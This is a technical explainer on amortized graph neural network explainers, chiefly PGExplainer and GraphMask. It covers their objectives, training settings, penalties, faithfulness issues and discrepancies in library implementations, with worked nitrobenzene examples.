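# Amortized graph explainers: PGExplainer, GraphMask and networks that learn to generate masks

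## What an amortized graph explainer is and when one is used

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining information from the node's neighbours. Researchers use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules and to analyse social networks, fraud and text, but the predictions come without reasons. A graph explainer is a procedure that takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns the part of the graph on which the prediction depends. GNNExplainer, the best-known early method, solves a new optimization problem for every prediction. An amortized explainer instead uses one small neural network, trained once on many inputs while the GNN stays frozen. It can then explain a new graph in a single pass. The two founding methods, PGExplainer and GraphMask, both date from 2020.

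### How a GNN reads a molecule

To turn a molecule into a graph, one makes each atom a node and each bond an edge. Every atom starts with a vector that records facts such as its element, and a bond may carry a label of its own, for instance single or double. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, message passing. One round of it, also called a layer, has three steps. Each neighbour $w$ of an atom $v$ sends $v$ a message, a vector that a learned function $M$ computes from the two atoms' current vectors $h_v$ and $h_w$ and the bond label $e_{vw}$. The GNN adds up the messages that arrive at $v$, which is the aggregation step. A second learned function $U$ then combines this sum with the old vector of $v$ to give the new one, which is the update:

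$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_v,\; \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw})\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and the functions $M$ and $U$ may differ from one round to the next.

In a nitro group, NO2, attached to a carbon ring, the nitrogen has two oxygens and one ring carbon as neighbours. After one round of message passing, the nitrogen's vector reflects all three. The ring carbon's vector reflects the nitrogen but not the oxygens, which are two bonds away and influence it only in the second round. In a GNN with $L$ layers, information travels at most $L$ bonds.

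Some GNNs make a prediction for each node, such as the role of one user in a social network. They apply a classifier to that node's final vector, so nothing more than $L$ steps away can affect the prediction. Others make one prediction for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. These need a readout function that pools the final vectors of all the nodes, and its result must not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. An edge can be decisive for one node and irrelevant for another in the same graph, so an explainer has to take account of which node a node-level prediction concerns, but it needs no such reference point for a whole-graph prediction.

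### One mask per input

An edge mask is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each edge, that sets how much of the edge to keep. At 1 the message along the edge passes unchanged, at 0 it disappears, and at 0.5 it arrives at half strength. Some GNNs also divide the sum of messages by the number of neighbours, so removing an edge changes the weight of the others. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) takes the number of neighbours from the unmasked graph, so that a mask of all ones returns exactly the original prediction.

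Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a mask that keeps the prediction while few edges remain. In outline, they minimize

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} \sigma(M_{ij}) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} H\big(\sigma(M_{ij})\big)$$

where $A$ is the table of which atoms share a bond, $X$ holds the atoms' features, $\Phi$ stands for the frozen weights of the GNN, and $M$ is a table of free numbers that the function $\sigma$ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The first term is small when the GNN still gives its original answer $\hat{y}$ on the masked graph. The second charges for every edge kept. The third, an entropy, is largest at 0.5 and so pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ for this one input, and a threshold then removes the weak edges. Ying and colleagues tried the method on MUTAG,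 a set of 4,337 molecules with labels for their mutagenic effect on a *Salmonella* bacterium, and in their example it picked out a carbon ring together with the chemical groups NH2 and NO2, which chemists know to be mutagenic.

### One network for all inputs

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each new molecule. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PGExplainer, reports 131,488 atoms and 266,894 edges in the MUTAG dataset. Each molecule therefore has about 30 atoms and 60 edges on average, with each bond evidently counted once in each direction. A per-instance explainer would fit about 60 numbers for one molecule and more than 250,000 for the whole dataset, and none of them would help explain a molecule outside it.

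An amortized explainer trains a network to output mask values instead of fitting the values directly. PGExplainer's network takes the final vectors of the two atoms that an edge connects and returns a score for that edge. With 40 inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units, it uses the same roughly 2,700 weights for every edge of every molecule. Its training objective is close to GNNExplainer's but sums over many inputs. After training, explaining a new molecule takes one pass over its edges, whereas GNNExplainer needs one pass per optimization step. The computation still grows with the number of edges, so the survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023), which describes it as constant, is slightly too favorable for graphs.

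Amortized explainers existed before they were applied to graphs. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a network to select the few features of each input that are most informative about a classifier's response. The network needs one forward pass per explanation, whereas popular methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP query the classifier thousands of times.

GraphMask uses amortization for a different reason. In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) warn of hindsight bias, where a search on a single example can find a tiny set of edges that reproduces the known answer even though the model relied on many more. To prevent this, they share the explainer's parameters across examples and restrict its inputs. It judges each message using only the vectors that the GNN had available when it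 computed that message, not later layers or the final prediction. PGExplainer also shares its parameters, but its network reads vectors from the GNN's last layer, so it lacks the second safeguard.

### A mask for the graph or a gate for each layer

PGExplainer produces one mask per graph, in which each edge keeps the same value at every layer. GraphMask produces a gate for each message at each layer that either keeps or drops the message, so a three-layer GNN yields three subgraphs. When a gate drops a message, GraphMask replaces the message with a learned vector.

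For example, suppose a two-layer GNN predicts some property of the ring carbon next to a nitro group, and consider the edge from one of the oxygens to the nitrogen. At layer 1, the message along this edge adds information about the oxygen to the nitrogen's vector, and at layer 2 the nitrogen passes that information on to the carbon. If the layer 1 message is deleted, no information about that oxygen reaches the carbon. The edge carries another message at layer 2, but this one changes only the nitrogen's final vector, which the prediction for the carbon never uses, so deleting it has no effect on the prediction. A single mask value for both layers has to be high to keep the first message, so it marks the second as important too. GraphMask can open the gate at layer 1 and close it at layer 2.

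If the GNN pools all the atoms at the end, every atom's final vector affects the prediction, and the argument no longer holds by construction. Only an experiment can then show whether an edge matters at just one layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a clear case in a three-layer question-answering model whose nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities in a set of documents. Most of its edges (73.5%) are of a residual type that joins two mentions when no other relation does. In the bottom layer, these edges made up 31.9% of all the messages that GraphMask retained, but it retained none of them in the two upper layers. An edge mask could show that these edges matter, but not that the model uses them only in the bottom layer, perhaps to gather context.

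*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) notes that one can assign importance either to the input graph or to the computation graph, the unrolled record of which node feeds which at each layer. The computation graph is more detailed, but a chemist who wants to see the responsible atoms in one drawing will probably prefer the input graph.

### What "global" means here

Luo and colleagues criticized GNNExplainer as local, meaning that each explanation accounts for a single prediction. They presented PGExplainer as a method with a global view of the GNN. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across inputs, for example that it labels molecules mutagenic when they contain NO2.

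NeurIPS reviewers of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) questioned its claim to provide global explanations. Reviewer 2 pointed out that each explanation still applies to one node or one graph, so the method is local unless the shared network is simple enough for a person to understand. The paper's opening figure attributes mutagenicity to the NO2 group, but the reviewer thought that extracting this common pattern from many separate masks would require further analysis. Reviewer 1 added that GNNExplainer can already handle a set of predictions. Ying and colleagues align the explanations of several nodes from one class and take a typical graph, called a prototype. Reviewer 3 found that the experiments did not fully demonstrate the local-versus-global argument.

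In their reply, which NeurIPS also published, Luo and colleagues said that all instances in the population share the parameters, and "That's why we call it a global method." They dismissed the prototypes as ad hoc analysis after the fact. They defended giving each molecule its own explanation, since some mutagens contain only NH2 and others only NO2. Reviewer 2 did not change position, and the NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked them to avoid the phrase "global explanations" in the paper. The published version still refers to a global view.

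The reviewers were right about the output, and the reply describes the training. Chen and colleagues had already worded this better when they wrote that their framework "*globally* learns a *local* explainer". Sharing a network does make scores more consistent across molecules. For whole-graph predictions, PGExplainer scores an edge using only the vectors at its two ends, so two bonds with identical end vectors get the same score in any molecule. GNNExplainer doesn't guarantee this. This consistency is also a limitation, because a bond may matter in one molecule but not in another due to atoms too far away to affect those vectors, and the shared network then can't tell the two cases apart.

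Papers label PGExplainer differently. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) lists it among the instance-level methods and contrasts it with XGNN, which generates a representative graph for each class. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) repeats the phrase "global view" to describe PGExplainer.

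### When to train one

Suppose training takes $C$ seconds, a per-instance method takes $p$ seconds per explanation and the trained explainer takes $q$. Training saves time overall after $C/(p-q)$ explanations. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports such thresholds for an explainer of image classifiers that trains for about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Including training, it took less total time than the slowest competing method after roughly 1,000 explanations and the fastest after roughly 19,000. The same calculation applies to graph explainers, which are usually much smaller and so probably have lower thresholds. A laboratory that screens 100,000 molecules with one GNN has a good case for training an explainer, but a chemist puzzled by three predictions would do better to run GNNExplainer three times. Luo and colleagues note that with a single training instance PGExplainer reduces to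 a per-instance method.

An amortized explainer also needs a fixed model, because it takes the GNN's internal vectors as input. Retraining the GNN can change what every coordinate of those vectors stands for, which leaves the explainer out of date. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adapts PGExplainer to find which connections inside a transformer carry out a given task, and fits a separate explainer for each pair of model and task. A team that retrains its GNN every week would have to retrain the explainer every week too, so a per-instance method is more sensible during development.

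A compromise is possible when most explanations can be rough but a few must be good. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn that amortized explainers in general can produce inaccurate and misleading results. They propose detecting the poor explanations and using extra computation to improve only those, starting from the network's output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

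This speed is of little use if the mask misdescribes the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible when it convinces people. An explanation can easily be one without the other. For example, if every mutagenic molecule in a training set contained a nitro group and, by an accident of collection, a chlorine atom, a GNN could learn to rely only on the chlorine. A mask on the nitro group would then convince a toxicologist but misdescribe the model. A mask on the chlorine would be faithful, though implausible, and more useful because it would expose the model's flaw.

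For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement and human-provided labels from any test of faithfulness. Work on graph explainers has often relied on such labels. Luo and colleagues treat NH2 and NO2 as the correct answer on MUTAG and measure how well the mask ranks the edges in these groups above the others. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) objects that the patterns planted in synthetic data reflect human reasoning, while the network may rely on a variant or a correlate of them. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) classifies this kind of score as a measure of plausibility. A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if there is separate reason to believe that the GNN uses the pattern.

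The alternative is to alter the graph and observe whether the GNN's prediction changes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes an explanation as sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else in the graph changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself does. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is low if either is very low. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic". A mask that keeps only one of them is sufficient but not necessary, because the GNN still predicts "mutagenic" from the other group when the first is removed. The paper proves that minimal explanations of this kind have zero faithfulness on some tasks, which is a concern for any explainer that penalizes size.

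Even these tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it describes validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that any explanation simplifies the model, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two disagree. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs. A shared explainer may well be more faithful for some molecules than for others.

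## Training PGExplainer, step by step

How much a PGExplainer mask can reveal about a GNN depends on its training objective. The method aims to find the subgraph that carries the most information about the prediction, and it uses several approximations to turn that aim into a trainable loss. Some of these approximations explain odd features of the finished masks.

### From mutual information to a loss function

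Luo and colleagues split the input graph $G_o$ into an explanatory subgraph $G_s$ and the remaining edges, which they take to be irrelevant. They look for the subgraph that shares the most information with the GNN's prediction $Y_o$:

$$\max_{G_s}\; MI(Y_o, G_s) = H(Y_o) - H(Y_o \mid G = G_s)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the GNN gives one class a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The term $H(Y_o)$ does not depend on the subgraph, because the GNN is frozen. Maximizing the mutual information is therefore equivalent to minimizing the conditional entropy $H(Y_o \mid G = G_s)$, the uncertainty that remains when the GNN receives only the subgraph. This objective does not penalize large subgraphs, so the whole graph may be the best "explanation" unless a separate size penalty is added.

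A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subgraphs. Nitrobenzene, a ring of six carbons with one nitro group, has nine bonds if one ignores the hydrogens, and a computer could easily try all 512 subgraphs. An average MUTAG molecule has about 30 bonds and more than a billion subgraphs. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the explanatory graph is a Gilbert random graph, in which each edge stays or goes independently of the others. Edge $(i,j)$ stays with probability $\theta_{ij}$, the probability of a whole subgraph is the product of the probabilities for its edges, and training only has to adjust $M$ numbers:

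$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{G_s \sim q(\Theta)}\big[H(Y_o \mid G = G_s)\big]$$

In principle, independent edge probabilities can still describe the best subgraph exactly, with 1 for its edges and 0 for all others. When probabilities fall in between, independence prevents the distribution from representing relationships between edges. For example, if either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, independent edges cannot express "one or the other" or "both oxygens or neither".

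The last replacement is cross-entropy for entropy. Suppose a GNN gives nitrobenzene a probability of 0.9 of being mutagenic, rightly or wrongly. One mask reproduces the 0.9, and its conditional entropy is 0.33. Another mask turns the prediction around, to a probability of 0.01, and has an entropy of only 0.06, because the GNN is now very sure of the opposite answer. Minimizing entropy would select the second mask. The cross-entropy

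$$H(Y_o, \hat{Y}_s) = -\sum_{c} P(Y_o = c)\,\log P(\hat{Y}_s = c)$$

compares the prediction $\hat{Y}_s$ on the masked graph with the original one. It is 0.33 for the first mask and 4.15 for the second. Luo and colleagues follow GNNExplainer here and give efficient optimization as the reason, but the change also corrects the goal. It gives up the link to mutual information, since the loss now measures agreement with the original prediction and no longer how much uncertainty remains. A mask that raises the probability to 0.99 scores worse (0.47) than one that leaves it at 0.9.

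The PGExplainer implementations in two open-source libraries, DIG (version 0.0.4) and DGL (version 2.0), use a slightly different loss. It includes only the negative logarithm of the probability that the GNN gives its originally predicted class on the masked graph. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.11 to 0.01, so this loss favors masks that make the GNN more confident than it was on the original graph.

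### The network that scores the edges

PGExplainer's shared network computes the keep probabilities in the form of logits. The logit of an edge, $\omega_{ij} = \log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}}$, is its keep probability on a scale without limits, where 0 stands for even odds. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain feed-forward network, produces it from the vectors $z$ of the nodes involved:

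$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j]) \;\text{ for graph tasks}, \qquad \omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v]) \;\text{ for node tasks}$$

The semicolons denote concatenation. In a node task, $v$ is the node whose prediction we want to explain. DGL includes the vector for $v$, but DIG leaves it out. Since DIG also takes the other two vectors from the full graph, it gives an edge the same score whichever node the user asks about.

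All these vectors are final-layer embeddings that the frozen GNN computes on the intact graph. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, each vector has 20 numbers and the GNN has three layers, so a final vector reflects everything up to three bonds away. In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen therefore influences the vector of every ring carbon except the one opposite the nitro group. This lets the MLP detect that a ring bond is near a nitro group, which helps it predict the right region, but it also means that the MLP scores messages using information the GNN computes after those messages are sent.

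For node tasks, the third vector raises the number of inputs to 60 and the number of weights to about 4,000. The *Supplementary Material* lists an output layer with 20 inputs, which must be a misprint because the hidden layer before it has 64 units. DIG and DGL both use 64 inputs for the output layer.

An MLP's output depends on the order of the two end vectors, so a bond between atoms $i$ and $j$ gets one score as $(i,j)$ and another as $(j,i)$. DIG and DGL average the two resulting weights before applying the mask.

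### Soft masks in training, hard subgraphs in the picture

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in a logit. A coin flip does not allow this, because its result either stays the same or jumps. Luo and colleagues replace it with the binary concrete distribution, a smooth stand-in whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1. For each edge one draws a random number $\epsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the weight

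$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ is the temperature. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the weight approaches a real coin flip with probability $\theta_{ij}$. A high temperature pulls all weights towards the middle. For an edge with a logit of −2, and so a keep probability of 0.12, the formula gives these weights:

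| Random draw $\epsilon$ | $\tau = 5$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 (the median) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

PGExplainer lowers the temperature from 5 to 2 during training. When the noise takes its median value, an edge that PGExplainer would remove with 88% probability still passes on 40% of each message at the start and 27% at the end. The chance that the edge's weight falls below 0.05 is about 3 in a million at the start and 2% at the end. This chance is even lower in DIG and DGL, because a bond's weight is the average of two separate draws and both have to be low. During training, the GNN therefore rarely runs on a graph from which this edge is effectively missing.

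A lower temperature would solve this but make learning harder. At the median draw, a small change in the logit changes the weight by about 0.05 times as much at temperature 5, 0.1 times as much at temperature 2, and almost nothing at 0.1. The *Supplementary Material* explains that the temperature stays high because nearly discrete graphs may hinder backpropagation, and reports that relatively high temperatures worked well in practice.

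Training uses a soft mask, but the reader of an explanation sees a selection of edges. Luo and colleagues rank the edges by score and draw the top $K$ in bold, where $K$ is the size of the planted motif for synthetic data and 10 for MUTAG. They treat the other edges as removed, although the MLP never trained on graphs without them. The GNN may well classify the softly masked molecule as mutagenic but the displayed subgraph as harmless, because the soft mask let through many weak messages from the ring. Running the GNN once on the displayed subgraph reveals such a mismatch, but a GNN can also misclassify a heavily cut graph because it is unlike anything in its training data.

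When DIG explains a graph, it omits the noise and temperature and passes the GNN the plain keep probability, 0.12 for this edge. By default, it then selects the 10 highest entries, which makes five bonds if the graph lists each bond in both directions. To compute its evaluation scores, it converts these edges into a hard set of atoms, which the training loss never measured.

### The training loop and its settings

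For graph tasks the published algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the frozen GNN once on each training graph, and store the final-layer vectors and the prediction.
2. For each graph, let the MLP compute a logit for every edge.
3. Draw one or more soft masks from these logits, and run the GNN on each masked graph.
4. Sum the cross-entropies over all graphs, add the penalties, and update the weights of the MLP by backpropagation. The gradient passes through the GNN, whose own weights stay fixed.
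5. Lower the temperature and return to step 2.

For node tasks, the algorithm first extracts the part of the graph within three steps of the node being explained, one step for each GNN layer.

The temperature falls by a constant factor per epoch, an epoch being one pass through the training graphs, and is about 3.2 halfway through. The published settings differ considerably from those in the two libraries:

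| Setting | Luo and colleagues | DIG defaults | DGL defaults and graph example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Size weight | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entropy weight | 1.0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Temperature | 5 to 2 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

DIG's default entropy weight differs from the published one by a factor of 2,000, so someone who keeps the defaults and reports the result as "PGExplainer" has run a noticeably different method.

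The number of updates per epoch differs between the published algorithm and its implementations. The published algorithm updates the weights after looping over all graphs, so 30 epochs mean 30 updates. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, so 30 updates would change each weight by at most about 0.09. DGL's graph example updates after every batch of 64 graphs. PyTorch Geometric's documentation for *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer* shows a loop of 30 epochs that calls the training function separately for each prediction. If every call makes one update, 30 epochs on all 4,337 MUTAG molecules come to about 130,000 updates.

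PyTorch Geometric's training function also takes the class to explain as an argument, so the user can pass either the GNN's own prediction or the label from the dataset. Only the prediction matches Luo and colleagues' objective. Their MUTAG model had a test accuracy of 0.87, so the prediction and the label differ for about one molecule in eight. For these molecules, training on labels would optimize the mask for a class that the GNN did not predict. The library does return an error if someone requests an explanation before training is complete, as a test in Debian's *test_pg_explainer.py* confirms.

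The DGL code seems to contain a more serious problem. During training, the function that computes the masked prediction returns it through PyTorch's `.data` attribute, which detaches it from the gradient computation. The prediction loss would then still appear in the printed total but have no effect on the MLP, and only the size and entropy penalties would train it. One can test an installed version by setting both penalty weights to zero and running a single update. If the MLP's weights do not change, the prediction loss is not contributing to the training.

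### What the penalties do

The size penalty is supposed to keep explanations small. Luo and colleagues write it as $\lVert\Omega\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the logits. Taken literally, this would penalize a logit of 4 (keep probability 0.98) as much as a logit of −4 (keep probability 0.02), and the penalty would be lowest at a logit of 0. It would thus pull every keep probability towards 0.5 rather than towards 0, even for edges that the MLP had rightly rejected.

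This is probably a slip in the notation, because the paper says that the term makes the explanatory graph sparse. But the journal version, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), keeps the formula. DIG and DGL instead sum the sampled weights $\hat{e}_{ij}$ after the sigmoid, so each edge adds its weight to the penalty and a removed edge adds nothing. The documentation of PyTorch Geometric's PGExplainer does not specify what its size term sums, so users need to check the source code to confirm that the sigmoid comes first.

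DIG's version computes a weight for every pair of atoms, bonded or not, and includes all of these weights in the size penalty. A molecule with 30 atoms has 900 ordered pairs, counting each atom with itself, but only about 60 of them are bonded. All weights start near 0.5, so the penalty starts at about 4.5 even at DIG's low setting of 0.01. By comparison, the prediction loss is 0.36 when the GNN gives the right class a probability of 0.7 on the masked graph. Lowering the weights of unbonded pairs does not change the prediction, but the same MLP also scores the bonds, so their weights are likely to fall too. The penalty also grows with the square of the number of atoms, which makes masks for large molecules sparser for no chemical reason.

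DIG and DGL apply the entropy penalty, which PGExplainer takes from GNNExplainer, to the sampled weights, so its effect depends on the temperature. At temperature 5, an edge needs a logit of almost 15, or a keep probability of 0.9999996, to reach a weight of 0.95 at the median draw. A strong entropy penalty at high temperature can therefore push the logits very far from zero.

Luo and colleagues suggest two further penalties, which they left out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair. The budget penalty, $\max(0, \sum \hat{e}_{ij} - B)$, applies only when the edge weights add up to more than a chosen budget $B$. Soft weights can satisfy it without removing any edges. For example, nine bonds with a weight of one third each stay within a budget of three, so the entropy penalty is needed as well. DGL combines the size and budget penalties into one term and uses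 the same number, 0.01 by default, as both the term's weight and the budget. The weights in any useful mask add up to more than 0.01, so in practice the term works like an ordinary size penalty.

The connectivity penalty compares edges that meet at a node. For two such edges with weights $a$ and $b$, it is the cross-entropy between them:

$$-a \log b \;-\; (1-a)\log(1-b)$$

The penalty for two neighboring edges is 0.33 if both weights are 0.9, and 2.08 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. It is also 0.33 if both weights are 0.1, so the term encourages neighboring edges to have similar weights but doesn't encourage keeping them. It also applies at the border of a motif, where an important bond meets an unimportant one and the weights should differ. If the penalty is too strong, the loss is lowest when all edges in the molecule have the same weight. The 2024 version computes the term from the keep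 probabilities instead of the sampled weights, which removes the sampling noise. Despite its name, DGL's `coff_connect` setting controls the weight of the entropy penalty, not this term.

Evidence on the penalties comes mainly from synthetic graphs. The *Supplementary Material* reports tests with size and entropy weights between 0 and 5, measuring how well the scores rank motif edges above the rest, with 1 as a perfect ranking. On BA-Shapes, a random graph with small house-shaped motifs attached, the result stayed between about 0.96 and 0.97. Performance was competitive without any penalty on every synthetic dataset except BA-Community, which joins two such graphs; there, the entropy term was important. The weak effect elsewhere is not very surprising, because a ranking ignores the scores' absolute values. A mask that gives motif edges 0.99 and all other edges 0.9 explains little, but its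 ranking is perfect. For connectivity, the supplement shows drawings of a single instance from a version of BA-Shapes with added random edges, in which a stronger penalty gave a more connected subgraph. This illustrates the idea but is little evidence of how often the penalty helps.

### Nitrobenzene from vectors to ranked bonds

The numbers in this example are invented, and each atom has a final vector of two entries instead of 20 so that the arithmetic is easy to check. Let C1 be the ring carbon that holds the nitro group, and number the others around the ring up to C6. The GNN returns (1.5, 0.5) for each oxygen, (1.5, 1.0) for the nitrogen, (0.5, 1.0) for C1, (0.4, 0.8) for C2 and C6, (0.1, 0.8) for C3 and C5, and (0.0, 0.8) for C4. In place of the MLP, take a simple formula that adds the two first entries and doubles the sum, then subtracts both second entries and another 2. For a bond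 between nitrogen and oxygen this gives $2 \times 3.0 - 1.5 - 2 = 2.5$. All nine bonds together look like this:

| Bond | Logit | Median weight at $\tau = 5$ | Median weight at $\tau = 2$ | Keep probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N–O (two bonds) | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| C1–N | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C1–C2, C1–C6 | −2.0 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| C2–C3, C5–C6 | −2.6 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
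| C3–C4, C4–C5 | −3.4 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Early in training, the GNN receives an N–O bond with about 1.5 times the weight of a C1–C2 bond. In the final mask the ratio is almost 8 to 1, which makes the difference between the bonds look much clearer than the evidence behind it.

Suppose that at temperature 5 the masked molecule gets a probability of 0.7 of being mutagenic, down from 0.9. The cross-entropy is then 0.44. No mask could reduce it by more than 0.12, because cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the original prediction. The mask weights add up to about 4.0, so a size penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 adds 0.20 to the loss. The entropy penalty averages 0.66 per bond and adds up to about 6.0 over the molecule. With an entropy weight of 1.0, the choice between averaging and summing makes a large difference, but Luo and colleagues do not specify which they use. DIG and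 DGL take the average.

To draw the explanation, we rank the bonds by logit and keep the top $K$. The top three are the bonds in the nitro group and its link to the ring, as a chemist would hope. The top five also include the two ring bonds at C1. With $K = 10$, the MUTAG setting, the explanation is the whole molecule if each bond is counted once, since there are only nine. With $K = 4$, the choice between C1–C2 and C1–C6 is arbitrary because their logits are equal, so showing only one of them in bold is not evidence that the GNN treats the two sides of the ring differently.

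### Split groups and collapsed masks

In this example the nitro group is a single chemical unit, but PGExplainer treats its three bonds as independent. If hard subgraphs were sampled from the keep probabilities in the table, 43% would contain the whole group and its link to the ring, another 43% would contain both N–O bonds but not the link, and 14% would contain exactly one N–O bond. A distribution over whole groups could always keep or drop all three bonds together, but independent edge probabilities can do this only if each is already 0 or 1.

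The same split can appear in the final picture, where the nitro group is disconnected from the ring if $K = 2$ or the threshold is slightly above 0.5. The two N–O bonds must get equal scores here, because both oxygens have the same single neighbor and a GNN that ignores bond labels gives them identical vectors. Their scores could differ in a GNN that distinguishes single from double bonds, since chemists usually draw one N–O bond as double and the other as single. A missing bond inside a group is therefore weak evidence that the GNN ignores that bond.

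A collapsed mask is a more complete failure, in which the edge values all end up near 0 or all near 1. A mask that collapses toward 0 might give our nine bonds values between 0.001 and 0.004. The top three would still appear in bold and could form the nitro group, so the drawing could look the same as one from a good mask. The simplest check is to look at the values, for instance in a histogram over all edges of many molecules.

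The mask collapses to 0 when the size penalty outweighs the harm that removing the edges does to the GNN's prediction. Sometimes this result is accurate. PGExplainer masks only edges and leaves the atoms' features in place, so a GNN whose prediction depends only on whether a molecule contains nitrogen and oxygen may need no bonds. A prediction of "not mutagenic" may also rest on the absence of a harmful group, which leaves nothing to highlight. Luo and colleagues similarly restrict their MUTAG scores to mutagenic molecules because the others have no explicit motif. In other cases the penalty is too strong, and the remedy is to lower the size weight and train again.

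Edge weights can all collapse to 1 if the size penalty is too weak or the GNN uses the whole graph. The entropy penalty can also cause this, because it pushes each weight away from 0.5, towards whichever of 0 or 1 is closer. All edges share one MLP, so an untrained network may give them all slightly positive logits, which the penalty then drives up together. Above a logit of about 17, a single-precision sigmoid rounds to exactly 1, so edges with different logits become tied. Luo and colleagues avoid these ties by ranking edges by their logits, while DIG ranks them after the sigmoid and can lose their order.

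## Training GraphMask, step by step

PGExplainer trains on soft masks, so a bond missing from the final explanation may still have passed on a quarter of its message during training. Even during training, GraphMask's gates can drop a message completely. To do this, Schlichtkrull and colleagues needed a substitute for the dropped message, a network that sets the gates, a limit on how much the prediction may change, and a source of randomness that can return exact zeros.

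### A substitute for each dropped message

Let $m_{u,v}^{(k)}$ be the message that node $u$ sends to node $v$ at layer $k$, and let $z_{u,v}^{(k)}$ be its gate, which is 1 (open) or 0 (closed). With GraphMask in place, node $v$ receives

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}^{(k)} = z_{u,v}^{(k)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

A closed gate replaces the message with a learned baseline $b^{(k)}$, a vector that all edges and inputs share at layer $k$. Training adjusts the baselines together with the gates.

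Deleting the message would be simpler, but it would change how many messages the node receives. The nitrogen in a nitro group has three neighbors. Without the message from one oxygen, it looks like the nitrogen in a nitroso group, which has two, and the GNN may respond to the lower number of neighbors rather than to the loss of the oxygen. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a GNN trained on graphs whose nodes all have many neighbors can become unstable when some nodes have few. An edge can therefore matter only because it affects normalization. The problem is probably worse in molecules, where most atoms have between one and four bonds and losing one is a large change.

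For example, suppose each message is a single number, and the nitrogen receives 3 from each oxygen and 1.2 from the ring carbon, for a total of 7.2. If the GNN responds only to totals above 7, deleting the carbon's message lowers the total to 6 and the response disappears, so the carbon seems essential. Replacing the message with a baseline of 1.1 gives 7.1 and preserves the response. The response therefore depends on the nitrogen having a third neighbor, but not on that neighbor being a carbon.

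A vector of zeros is not a neutral substitute either. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, a sister method for transformer language models. The paper points out that multiplying by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information. GraphMask's results hint that this matters. The question-answering model described below has an accuracy of 59.0%. Accuracy falls to 33.1% when all bottom-layer edges are dropped, but only to 45.2% when a baseline replaces every message at every layer, even though the second change removes more information about the graph. If the edges were dropped by plain deletion, which the GraphMask paper does not specify, part of the fall to 33.1% comes from the deletion itself.

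The baseline preserves the number of neighbors, so a GNN that predicted toxicity by counting bonds could keep its prediction with every gate closed, and the explanation would be empty. The baseline also need not resemble any message that a real atom could produce. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) instead replaces the masked fragment of a molecule with generated fragments, so that the GNN always receives a valid molecule.

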